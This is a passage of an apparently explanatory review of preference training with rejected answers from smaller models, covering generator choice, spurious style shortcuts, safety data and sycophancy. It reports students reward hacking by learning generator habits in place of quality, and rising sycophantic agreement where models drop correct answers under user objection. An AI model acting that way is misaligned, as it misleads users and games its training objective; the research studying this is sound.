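| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
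| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

All 18 configurations beat both kinds of self-generated negative. Part of the difference arises because the student's own negatives left the 7B and 14B students worse than before DPO, and the 32B student worse than further SFT would have. Negatives from the student's earlier version beat those from its current version at every size, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, in line with *SODA*.

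Negatives from the smallest generator, the 0.5B model, worked best only for the 7B student. The 3B model's negatives worked best for the 14B student, and the 7B model's for the two largest. For the three larger students, negatives from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters also worked better than self-generated ones, even though those models belong to a different family from the students.

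Smaller models also need less computation. Cai and colleagues estimate computation by multiplying a generator's parameters by the number of tokens it reads and writes. By this measure, smaller generators use 0.9% to 50.1% as much as the student's earlier version. In a timed test, however, the 0.5B model took 1.22 GPU hours and the 14B model took 2.37, so the smaller model used about half as much time, compared with the 4% given by the estimate. The 0.5B model writes longer answers, averaging 467 tokens to the 14B model's 305. On the other hand, the estimate counts only the answers that ended up in the dataset, and a strong student has to write more answers before it produces a wrong one.

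### Where the advantage shrinks

Smaller generators look best when scores are averaged over four samples. Cai and colleagues also counted the problems that a student solved at least once in four attempts. By that count, the 14B student scored 73.7% when trained on negatives from its own current version, higher than with negatives from three of its four smaller generators. The 32B student scored 76.0% with its own negatives, higher than with those from four of its five smaller generators. Smaller models' negatives seem to have made these students more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, more than they helped them solve new ones.

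With greedy decoding, the advantage nearly disappears for the largest student. The 72B model solved 68.3% of problems after training on negatives from its earlier version, and between 68.1% and 68.6% after training on negatives from smaller models. On four outside coding benchmarks, 16 of the 18 configurations using smaller models' negatives scored higher on average than those using the earlier version's. The two exceptions were the 0.5B and 1.5B generators with the 32B student.

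In maths, Cai and colleagues used chosen responses from DeepSeek-R1 and kept only negatives with a wrong final answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the 14B student scored 82.0 to 83.2 with negatives from smaller Qwen models, 81.3 with negatives from its own earlier version and 80.9 with negatives from its current version. The 72B student scored 91.8 with its earlier version's negatives, and only one of four smaller Qwen models gave a better result. Results on the AIME competition problems were too erratic to rank the sources. For example, the 7B student scored 22.9 with the 1.5B model's negatives and 11.7 with the 3B model's.

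### How a negative moves the student

To work out which negatives help, Cai and colleagues approximate the student near the start of DPO by a simpler model:

$$\pi_v(y \mid x) = \frac{S(y \mid x)\, e^{\,v \cdot \phi(x,y)}}{Z_v(x)}$$

Here $S$ is the reference model, $v$ is the change in the student's parameters so far, and $Z_v(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the log-probability of answer $y$. It stays fixed, which makes the model linear. A DPO step on one pair moves $v$ in the direction $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$.

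Let $\hat u$ be the direction in which a small step raises the student's success rate fastest, and let $\bar\phi_0(x)$ be the average of $\phi$ over some set of negatives that serves as a baseline. Each new negative then has a transfer score:

$$k(x,y) = \hat u \cdot \big(\bar\phi_0(x) - \phi(x,y)\big)$$

The score is positive if using $y$ in place of a baseline negative moves the student's first step further in the useful direction. Two numbers summarize a source of negatives. Its transfer mass, $a = \mathbb{E}\,|k|$, is the average absolute score. Its adverse share, $c$, is the fraction of that mass from negative scores. The average score, or net transfer, is $a(1 - 2c)$.

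Three sources with invented scores show how the quantities interact:

| Scores | Transfer mass | Adverse share | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for 80% of answers, −1 for 20% | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| +1 for 55%, −1 for 45% | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| +0.3 for 50%, −0.1 for 50% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The source in the middle row has strong effects that mostly cancel out. The source in the bottom row has only weak effects, both in the wrong direction and in the useful one.

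Cai and colleagues prove that the gain in success rate over the baseline, $G$, satisfies

$$G \ge K\,a\,(1 - 2c) - E$$

where $K$ grows in proportion to the total length of the training steps and $E$ grows with its square. For a short enough run, any source with positive net transfer therefore beats the baseline. For a long one, the guarantee becomes empty.

One example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. The chosen response is `max(xs)`. One wrong answer, `min(xs)`, returns the smallest number. Another, `max(0, max(xs))`, works unless every number is negative, in which case it returns 0. Preferring the correct program to `min(xs)` teaches the student to pick the largest number. `max(0, max(xs))` already does that, so when it is the rejected response, the shared part cancels and the student learns only that including the zero is a mistake.

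Such a near miss is the ideal negative for a student whose only remaining error is the stray zero. It may be worse than neutral text for a student that still confuses largest and smallest, because it doesn't train that student to pick the largest. Cai and colleagues suspect that after SFT on a strong teacher's solutions, the student's own errors are often near misses from which it can learn little.

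Nobody can observe $a$ and $c$ directly in a real student, so the theory doesn't show which source of negative examples should work better. Cai and colleagues used the theory to choose three experiments.

### Mixing the sources

The net transfer of a mixture is the weighted average of its sources' net transfers. A student's results should therefore improve steadily as more of its negatives come from the better source. Cai and colleagues tested this on the 14B student by randomly assigning each prompt a negative from Llama 3.2 1B or from the student's earlier version:

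| Share from Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

Results improved at every step, but the first quarter brought just over half of the total gain, so a developer who already has self-generated negatives could benefit from replacing only some of them. Mixing in answers from Qwen 2.5 3B raised results along a similar curve, from 59.58 to 62.63.

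### Negatives without the original mistakes

If a negative helps by showing the student a mistake to avoid, it should lose most of its value when it no longer answers the prompt. In the next experiment, Cai and colleagues paired each smaller model's wrong program with a different problem. They renamed its main function to fit and kept it only if it failed the new problem's tests. In a more extreme version, they also shuffled the program's tokens, which left no working code and no recognisable mistake. They used gibberish of the same length as the comparison.

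| Student | Further SFT | Gibberish | Shuffled tokens | Another problem's program | Matching program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Programs for the wrong problem gave the 72B student about half the advantage over gibberish that matching programs did, and gave the 7B student the full advantage. Shuffled tokens also beat gibberish every time, but by at most 0.73 points. Cai and colleagues conclude that part of the gain comes from the general structure and vocabulary of code rather than from errors specific to each prompt.

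The shuffled-code result weakens the case for matching negatives to the student's mistakes, since shuffled code contains no mistake to correct. It also makes it harder to tell why smaller models' outputs work as negatives. The student may be learning to avoid features common in small models' programs, some of which may be unrelated to why those programs fail. The specific errors still matter, most of all for the 72B student, which gained another 1.17 points when the programs matched their prompts.

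### Negatives that the student is less likely to write

The remaining experiment concerns how probable each negative is under the reference model, which here is the student after SFT. For the 14B student, the table gives the average log-probability per token as a typical token probability (a geometric mean).

| Source of the negatives | Typical token probability | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
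| Current version | 92% | 58.2 |
| Earlier version | 80% | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 61.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76% | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 75% | 62.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 68% | 62.5 |

Students tend to perform better when trained on less likely negatives. The correlation between the negatives' likelihood and the student's performance is −0.87 here and ranges from −0.75 to −0.97 across the four students, though each figure is based on only five to eight sources. Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B model's answers were slightly more likely than the earlier version's, yet training on them gave a result two points higher.

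To separate the effect of likelihood from that of the generator, Cai and colleagues had each generator write eight candidates per prompt. They built three datasets by selecting candidates in different ways: favouring the less likely ones, choosing at random, and favouring the more likely ones. They used a prompt only if the three selected answers failed the same share of tests and differed by at most 32 tokens in length.

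| Generator | Less likely | Random | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| 14B student, earlier version | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Less likely answers made better negatives for every generator, by as much as 1.26 points, but the choice of generator mattered more. The less likely answers from the student's earlier version had the same average log-probability per token as the random ones from the 3B model, yet the student scored three points lower when trained on the earlier version's answers. Something other than their likelihood therefore makes the student's own answers poor negatives.

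A weak training signal only partly explains why the student's own outputs were worse negatives than smaller models' outputs. On 128 prompts, the average gradient from the current version's negatives was half the size of that from the 0.5B model's, as one would expect when most of the gradient cancels. But the earlier version's negatives gave as strong a gradient as those from several smaller models and still trained a worse student. Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the ranking. The chosen responses lost probability with every source of negatives, and the loss was largest with the 1.5B and 3B models, whose negatives trained better students than self-generated ones did.

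### How this fits with the softmax argument

According to the softmax argument, lowering the probability of an answer that the student rarely writes pushes probability towards the student's most likely output, which can damage the model. In these experiments, however, less likely negatives gave better results. The argument and the results conflict less than they seem to, but the explanation that follows is an inference that Cai and colleagues did not test.

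Even in the least likely set of negatives in these experiments, built from the 0.5B model's candidates, the typical token had a probability of about 50%. The strong squeezing in Ren and Sutherland's simulation came from a label with almost no probability. Gibberish is closer to that case, but it added almost nothing for three of the four students, so low likelihood alone does not make a negative useful.

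A mild squeeze may also help a student that has just learned from GPT-4o's correct solutions, because its most likely answer is often right. Pushing down answers that the student writes often has the opposite effect and spreads probability over its alternatives. If so, self-generated negatives should do more harm when the student samples its answers than when it decodes greedily. Cai and colleagues' results allow a check. The next table shows how many points each student loses when it samples:

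| Student | Further SFT | Smaller models' negatives | Earlier version's | Current version's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.3 | 2.0–2.4 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 14B | 1.6 | 1.6–2.8 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 32B | 1.5 | 0.7–1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 72B | 1.5 | 0.8–1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Students trained against their current version lose the most at every size, as the softmax argument predicts. This would also explain why these students do relatively well with four attempts, since more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. With greedy decoding, training against the current version scores higher than further SFT for the 14B student (63.3 to 62.5) and the 72B student (68.0 to 66.5). The student may therefore learn something from its own mistakes, as the gradient argument predicts, but lose the benefit because its answers become less consistent. Tracking the probability of the student's greedy answer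 during training would test this more directly.

### Other tasks and other teachers

Cai and colleagues' result covers tasks where a program can check the answer. In conversation or creative writing, no test can confirm that a negative is worse than the chosen answer, so the developer has to rely on which model wrote it. That may favour smaller models further, since a strong student's answers are more likely to be as good as the chosen ones. But *SODA* made the only comparison of this kind on conversation, and there the student's own answers worked better as negatives than those of a model its own size.

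The chosen responses also came from much stronger models, and the students had already been trained with SFT on the same teacher's answers. That SFT probably makes self-generated negatives less effective, because it brings the student's answers closer to the chosen ones. It is unknown whether smaller models' responses would still make better negatives without it. Geng and colleagues' main recipe differs even more, because a small model also writes the chosen response.

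An older experiment seems to favour larger generators. *PORT* trained Falcon2-11B on single steps of school maths solutions and compared several sources of wrong steps. It randomly replaced the digits in all the model-written steps.

| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 55.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 53.7 | 29.9 |
| Llama 7B | 56.1 | 30.7 |
| The student after an earlier round of DPO | 55.7 | 33.5 |
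| The correct step with its digits changed | 58.9 | 35.0 |

The 7B model's negatives beat the 2B model's on both tests, and *PORT* concludes that larger weak models produce more informative negatives. The comparison is weak evidence for this, however, because the two generators come from different families and replacing the digits removed much of what was distinctive about their errors. With three negatives for each correct step, the order reversed on AQuA, with 35.0 for the 2B model and 29.6 for the 7B model. Both generators are smaller than the student, so the result conflicts less with Cai and colleagues' than it first appears. The best generator in their data was also often a few sizes above the smallest.

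Negatives made by changing the digits of the correct step worked best on both tests. They match the chosen response except for their numbers, so nearly all of the contrast is in the arithmetic. Neither the student nor a smaller model is likely to write them.

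## When the model learns to recognise the generator instead of quality

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any difference in their habits, like the numbered plan in the cupcake pair, helps predict the label. The student can then lower its loss by copying the larger model's habits, whether or not they make an answer better.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues work out how much such habits reveal about which model wrote a response, and test how they affect training. They call a habit a spurious feature if the developer wants the student neither to favour nor to avoid it. The usual examples are length, formatting and style.

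### How much one habit gives away

Suppose that the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who can't judge quality could still guess the labels by picking the answer with headings, and tossing a coin when both answers have them or neither does. If headings in one answer are unrelated to headings in the other, 100 pairs come out like this:

| Answers with headings | Pairs | Correct guesses |
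|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 56 | 56 |
| Only the rejected one | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 24 | 12 |
| Neither | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The general formula takes two steps. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have some feature $f$. The guesser is always right when only the chosen answer has it, always wrong when only the rejected one does, and right half the time otherwise, so

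$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\Big)$$

Pairs in which both answers have the feature add equally to $p_w$ and $p_l$. The difference in brackets is therefore just $p_w - p_l$, and

$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_w - p_l\big|$$

The formula takes an absolute value because some features are more common in the smaller model's answers, and the guesser then picks the answer without the feature. If the rate is 80% in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, the formula gives 75% again. Curci and colleagues want every spurious feature to have an accuracy of 50%, so that it doesn't help predict the label.

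The formula covers one habit at a time, but a student can use many at once. If the larger model shows each of several unrelated habits in 60% of its answers and the smaller model shows each in 40%, a single habit predicts 60% of the labels. A student that picks the answer with more of these habits would predict about 82% of the labels with ten habits and 97% with forty. GPT-4o agreed with Geng and colleagues' size labels on only 80.5% of pairs, so a student that judged quality exactly as GPT-4o does would fit those labels no better than one that counted ten such habits.

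### Why more data does not remove the bias

Chance imbalances shrink as a dataset grows. If both models used headings in half their answers, luck would typically shift the accuracy by 3.5 points in 100 pairs, but by only 0.35 points in 10,000. The gap between 80% and 30% doesn't shrink with more data because it comes from how the two models write, so every extra batch of pairs reinforces the same habit.

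An average over the whole dataset can also hide the bias. In this example, half of the prompts are maths problems and half are conversation:

| Prompts | Larger model's answers with headings | Smaller model's answers with headings | Accuracy of guessing by headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Conversation | 30% | 80% | 75%, by picking the answer without headings |
| All | 55% | 55% | 50% |

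A developer who checks only the totals finds nothing wrong, but the student's answers depend on the prompt, so it can learn to add headings to maths answers and leave them out of conversation. Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds within any subject area. Using one pair of models for maths and another for conversation therefore doesn't help, since each area still has only two generators.

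### Single pairs against many models

For their experiments, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many models wrote the answers in that dataset, and an LLM judge ranked them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts, generated new answers with two models from one family, and labelled the larger model's answers as chosen. They then ran DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs on either version. The table gives the change in each student's average over seven benchmarks:

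| Student | Judged answers from many models | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Four other pairs gave similar results: Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B. Four students trained on each of the five pairs, and 17 of the 20 runs improved the student, but the average gain per student was only 0.14 to 0.82 points. Mistral 7B was the only student for which any single pair matched the judged data, and it gained little from either.

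The dataset's developers had collected the prompts for OLMo 2, so they may not have suited these students. Curci and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with OLMo2-1B-SFT. It gained 4.80 points on the judged data and lost an average of 0.14 across the five single pairs. The two Qwen3 pairs raised its score slightly, and the other three lowered it.

These comparisons change two things at once, because the multi-model data also has a judge. Better labels could account for some of the difference.

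### Signs of the shortcut

If students learn the generators' habits, those habits should be easy to find in the data. Length is the obvious one to check, and the next table shows it alongside the average gain of the four students trained on every pair.

| Data | Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judged answers from many models | 55% | +2.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | +1.0 |
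| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 0.0 |

Always picking the longer answer would recover 87% of the Gemma labels. But the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length bias, and students still gained much less from them than from the judged data.

Curci and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could tell chosen answers to GSM8K problems from rejected ones by their formatting. They gave it 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists, boxed results and the marks that introduce a final answer, but left out length. For one of the OLMo 2 pairs, the classifier scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For a second pair, which they picked to show how extreme the bias can be, it did so 100% of the time.

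The classifier had no information about whether the arithmetic was right, so the shortcut was available. It is harder to establish whether the students used it. Curci and colleagues point to reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the student has raised the chosen answer's probability more than the rejected one's. It was about 27 points higher with single pairs than with the judged data, yet the students trained on single pairs improved less on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, meaning the student gets better at the training objective without getting better at the tasks.

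That inference assumes that the quality gap was the same in both datasets, but the two datasets had no answers in common. If the gap was wider in the single pairs, their labels would also be easier to fit. Some formatting may also be a sign of quality. A small model that leaves out a mark the prompt asked for has made a mistake, and the student should learn to avoid it.

The single pairs were also more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the student. A rate of $10^{-6}$ often did substantial damage, so Curci and colleagues had to extend their search down to $10^{-8}$. This sensitivity would fit with every pair pushing the student in the same direction. But a student barely changes at such low rates, which may be one reason so many of the gains are close to zero.

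### More generators without a judge

A direct test would remove the habits from the data, but they vary too much between subjects for anyone to list them all. Curci and colleagues instead increased the number of generators. If the pair of models changes from prompt to prompt, the accuracy of guessing by a feature depends on the average difference:

$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[p_w - p_l\big]\Big|$$

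When the pairs come from many models, a model that often uses headings may write the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. If a judge labels the answers by quality alone, and quality is unrelated to headings, then chosen and rejected answers will use headings equally on average, so headings won't predict the label. But if better models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label no matter how many models are used.

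Without a judge, a developer can't reliably rank models from different families by size. Gemma 2 2B, for example, outperforms the larger Qwen1.5 4B. Curci and colleagues instead sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on instruction following, maths and code. For each prompt, they drew models from two different tiers and labelled the higher tier's answer as chosen. They also mixed seven of the models from the single-pair experiments, with three always writing the chosen answers and the other four always writing the rejected ones.

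| Student | Average of single pairs | Seven generators | Nine generators in tiers | Judged answers from many models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |
| Average | +0.42 | +0.65 | +1.01 | +2.54 |

On average, using nine generators closed just over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and judged data. Nearly all of the improvement came from IFEval, where the average gain was 1.5 points with single pairs, 6.6 with nine generators and 9.5 with judged data. Across the other six benchmarks, nine generators did no better than single pairs. Olmo 3's developers also found that size-labelled pairs reduced the student's ability to follow instructions, so the shortcut may damage this skill most.

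The tiers leave much of the shortcut in place. The three top models write only chosen answers and the three bottom models only rejected ones, so most of their habits still predict the label. Suppose the top tier uses headings in 80% of its answers and the bottom tier in 30%. If the three combinations of tiers are equally common, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers is two thirds of that 50-point gap. Guessing the label from headings is then right 67% of the time, down from 75% with a single pair of models. The nine models also differ in ability from those in the single pairs, so their wider range of quality may have helped.

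### Why Geng and colleagues found the opposite

Geng and colleagues matched judged data with one pair of small models, and they did so with two students. The closer comparison is OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which gained 5 points, while Curci and colleagues' OLMo2-1B-SFT gained nothing on average. Several differences might explain this:

- **Both generators may have been too strong for the student.** In the three pairs that harmed OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model that wrote the rejected answers scores at least 67% on GSM8K, compared with the student's 52%. In two of them, it was the finished version of the student itself. Geng and colleagues saw harm when both answers were much better than the student's own. This can't be the whole story, because other small students did better with the OLMo 2 pairs than with the Qwen3 ones.
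- **The quality gap may have been too small.** Gemma 2 27B beats the 9B version by only one point on GSM8K, so few of their maths answers can have differed in correctness.
- **Length pointed the other way.** Geng and colleagues' chosen answers are shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens to 777. They suspect that small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the limit, and in three of their five pairs the chosen answer was usually longer.
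- **Training was longer.** With batches of 32, Geng and colleagues took between 3,100 and 8,300 steps at similar learning rates, against 1,000.
- **The search for good settings was wider.** Geng and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset and kept the best of five random seeds. If averages varied by half a point between seeds, picking the best would add about 0.6 points, far less than the gain.

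A result from Geng and colleagues suggests that the shortcut did little harm in their data. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, about a fifth of the labels changed, so recognising the generator no longer always gave the right label. If students had been relying on the shortcut at the expense of quality, the new labels should have helped, but the average score didn't improve. There may simply be fewer stylistic differences between Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B than between the models Curci and colleagues paired. Running the style classifier on Geng and colleagues' data would be an easy way to test this.

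### Pairs from several models in safety training

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to conclude that data from several models makes training worse, the opposite of Curci and colleagues' conclusion. They studied safety by training six open student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. GPT-4o then scored each student's answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The last column shows the share of answers with the worst score, averaged over the six students.

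| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who picks the labels | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred answer | The student's | Nobody | 57% |
| A larger open model's | The student's | Nobody | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | The student's | Nobody | 54% |
| Best from six models of the student's size | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28% |
| The dataset's preferred answer | The dataset's other answer | People | 26% |
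| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same 11 | Reward model | 22% |
| The student's best | The student's worst | Reward model | 14% |

The two papers use "multi-model" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for pairs of a GPT-4o answer and a student answer, because two models wrote them. Curci and colleagues would call that a single pair, because each model always has the same role. In both papers, fixed roles gave the worst results, and using a judge or reward model to choose from a pool of answers did better.

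Wang and colleagues tested a case that Curci and colleagues didn't, in which one model writes both answers. Recognising the generator then doesn't help predict the label, and a habit in the model's writing can predict it only if the reward model scores that habit higher. When the answers are pooled from several models, the generator still gives some clue to the label if the reward model scores certain models' answers higher. For all six students, training on the student's own answers worked better than training on either pool.

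Whenever GPT-4o supplied all the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, after which the pairs had almost no weight in training. A linear classifier could separate these answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Across the student models and datasets, safety was best when the classifier did moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that when chosen and rejected answers are very hard to separate, they may not differ clearly in safety either.

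Whether anyone checked that the chosen answer was safer could also explain much of the gap. A reward model or a person did so in four of the datasets, but nobody did in the three worst. Only the comparison between the student's own answers and the pools holds the reward model fixed, and that difference is much smaller. It also depends on the safety measure. By a second measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, students trained on the pool of 11 models were safer on average than those trained on their own answers. This may be because the self-trained students refuse in other words. One of them answered a request for hacking code by calling it "not appropriate for this platform".

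A model's own answers can also be a poor source of preference pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on them sharply reduced refusals because both answers in most pairs were refusals.

Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the datasets on general benchmarks, whereas Curci and colleagues did. But Wang and colleagues' five benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense. They don't include instruction following or school maths, where Curci and colleagues' student models gained the most from judged data.

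### Controlling length and format

The usual remedy is to remove the most obvious differences between chosen and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues tried this with pairs in which the dataset's answer was chosen and Llama 2 7B's was rejected. Without any control, the student answered 51% of the harmful requests.

| Control | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Same average length for chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
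| Stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal scores for relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of the controls helped much. With 100 test requests, changes of this size could be due to chance, so the figures don't show that cleaning up the format did harm. Matching the average length is also a weak control, because two sets of answers can have the same average while one varies far more.

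The example with forty habits suggests why such controls help less than hoped. Removing five of the habits lowers the accuracy of the guesses only from about 97% to 96%. A developer can remove the differences that are easy to name, but the student can still use the others.

Controls can still stop the student from learning a particular habit the developer dislikes, such as writing too much. One such control is to change the loss. If every token in an answer becomes 1% more likely, a 400-token answer gains about 4 units of log-probability and a 200-token answer about 2, so DPO rewards the longer answer more for the same change. Dividing by length, as Geng et al. and Curci et al. do, removes this advantage. But it doesn't change the labels, so if most chosen answers are long, the student can still learn to write long answers.

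Developers can also change the data, either by limiting the difference in length between the two answers, as Olmo 3's developers did, or by keeping equal numbers of pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Balancing the OLMo 2 pairs this way would discard few of them. With Gemma 2 27B over 9B, the chosen answer is longer in 87% of pairs, so balancing would discard about 74% of the data. The balance also has to hold within each subject, or the student can learn to write long answers to some kinds of prompt and short answers to others.

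Using a judge weakens the link between generator and label but can introduce a length bias. Geng and colleagues' student wrote answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts that were about 200 characters longer when trained on GPT-4o's labels than when trained on size labels. Mixing both kinds of pair, as in Olmo 3 Instruct, dilutes each bias. For example, if guessing by headings is right for 75% of the size labels and 50% of the judge's labels (chance), it is right for 62.5% of the labels in an even mix, provided that the judged pairs cover the same subjects.

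## Effects on sycophancy and safety

Besides skill and style, larger and smaller models may differ in how often they refuse harmful requests or how easily they give way when a user disagrees. Labelling answers by model size ignores these differences, so whatever the smaller model does more often becomes associated with rejected answers.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured one such trait. Sycophantic agreement is a model's tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objects. Qwen3 32B did so 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6% of the time, and these two models wrote Olmo 3's size-labelled pairs. Suppose that 1,000 pairs came from conversations in which a user wrongly objects, and that each model gave in independently of the other:

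| Who drops the correct answer | Pairs | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 32B model (chosen) | 135 | Give in |
| Only the 0.6B model (rejected) | 5 | Stand firm |
| Both | 1 | Neither |
| Neither | 859 | Neither |

The response that stands firm would be rejected in 135 pairs and chosen in only five, so DPO would make standing firm less likely. If the smaller model refused harmful requests more often than the larger one, DPO would discourage refusals in the same way.

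### Measuring sycophantic agreement

Blank and colleagues give a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, let it answer, and then object. They test each of 11 objections of varying force, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", on the same 1,000 questions. All 49 models answer these questions correctly at first, so any change is for the worse. The next table shows the share of correct answers that Olmo 3 7B abandons, averaged over the objections.

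| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on the full preference data | 31.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on size-labelled pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on size-labelled pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT, then further SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

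The rate more than doubles during DPO and stays high through reinforcement learning. Size-labelled pairs raise it three times as much as judged pairs do. A student trained on size-labelled pairs gives in almost three times as often as Qwen3 32B, whose answers it learned to prefer. Geng and colleagues' student similarly went beyond its training data when it wrote 81 bold sections.

Reversing the labels nearly eliminates sycophantic agreement, but it isn't a usable remedy because the student's accuracy on the full MMLU fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. The drop was partly due to the student learning to write long answers that the test cut off.

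The rise also occurs with prompts and an SFT model other than Olmo 3's. Tülu-3-8B-SFT abandons 11.4% of its correct answers, and its developers lowered that to 7.0% with DPO on judged data. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts but took the answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

### The contrast between the generators

Blank and colleagues trace the transfer to the log-ratio of the two generators' probabilities, the same reward that Pan and colleagues derived. For a single trait, they approximate it by

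$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected generators give in. For Qwen3 32B and 0.6B this is about 3.1. It is zero for generators that give in equally often, and negative if the rejected generator gives in more.

To test the explanation, they trained 15 more students on the same prompts with answers from other pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama models. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. A few pairs help to separate the trait from model size:

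| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator's rate | Rejected generator's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model gives in more often. As the explanation predicts, the student gave in more often after learning to prefer the smaller model's answers, but not after learning to prefer the larger model's. With Qwen3 14B and 4B, the smaller model also gives in slightly more often, but the student's rate of giving in nearly doubled when it learned to prefer the larger model's answers and halved when the labels were reversed.

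The high correlation also depends heavily on one model. Qwen3 0.6B, whose rate is 0.6%, appears in six pairs, and their log-ratios are far more extreme than any others. Without those six pairs, the log-ratio calculated from the published rates accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The contrast between generators clearly matters, since changing the generators or reversing the labels changes the result on identical prompts. But the generators' own rates of giving in predict the result poorly when the difference between them is small.

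The effect also appears with preference losses other than DPO. Blank and colleagues tried six, including ORPO and two versions of APO, and the students' rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%. The highest figure, for APO-down, is unreliable because that student gave no readable answer to almost half of the objections. Further SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so imitation explains only part of the rise.

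### A trait that no single pair shows

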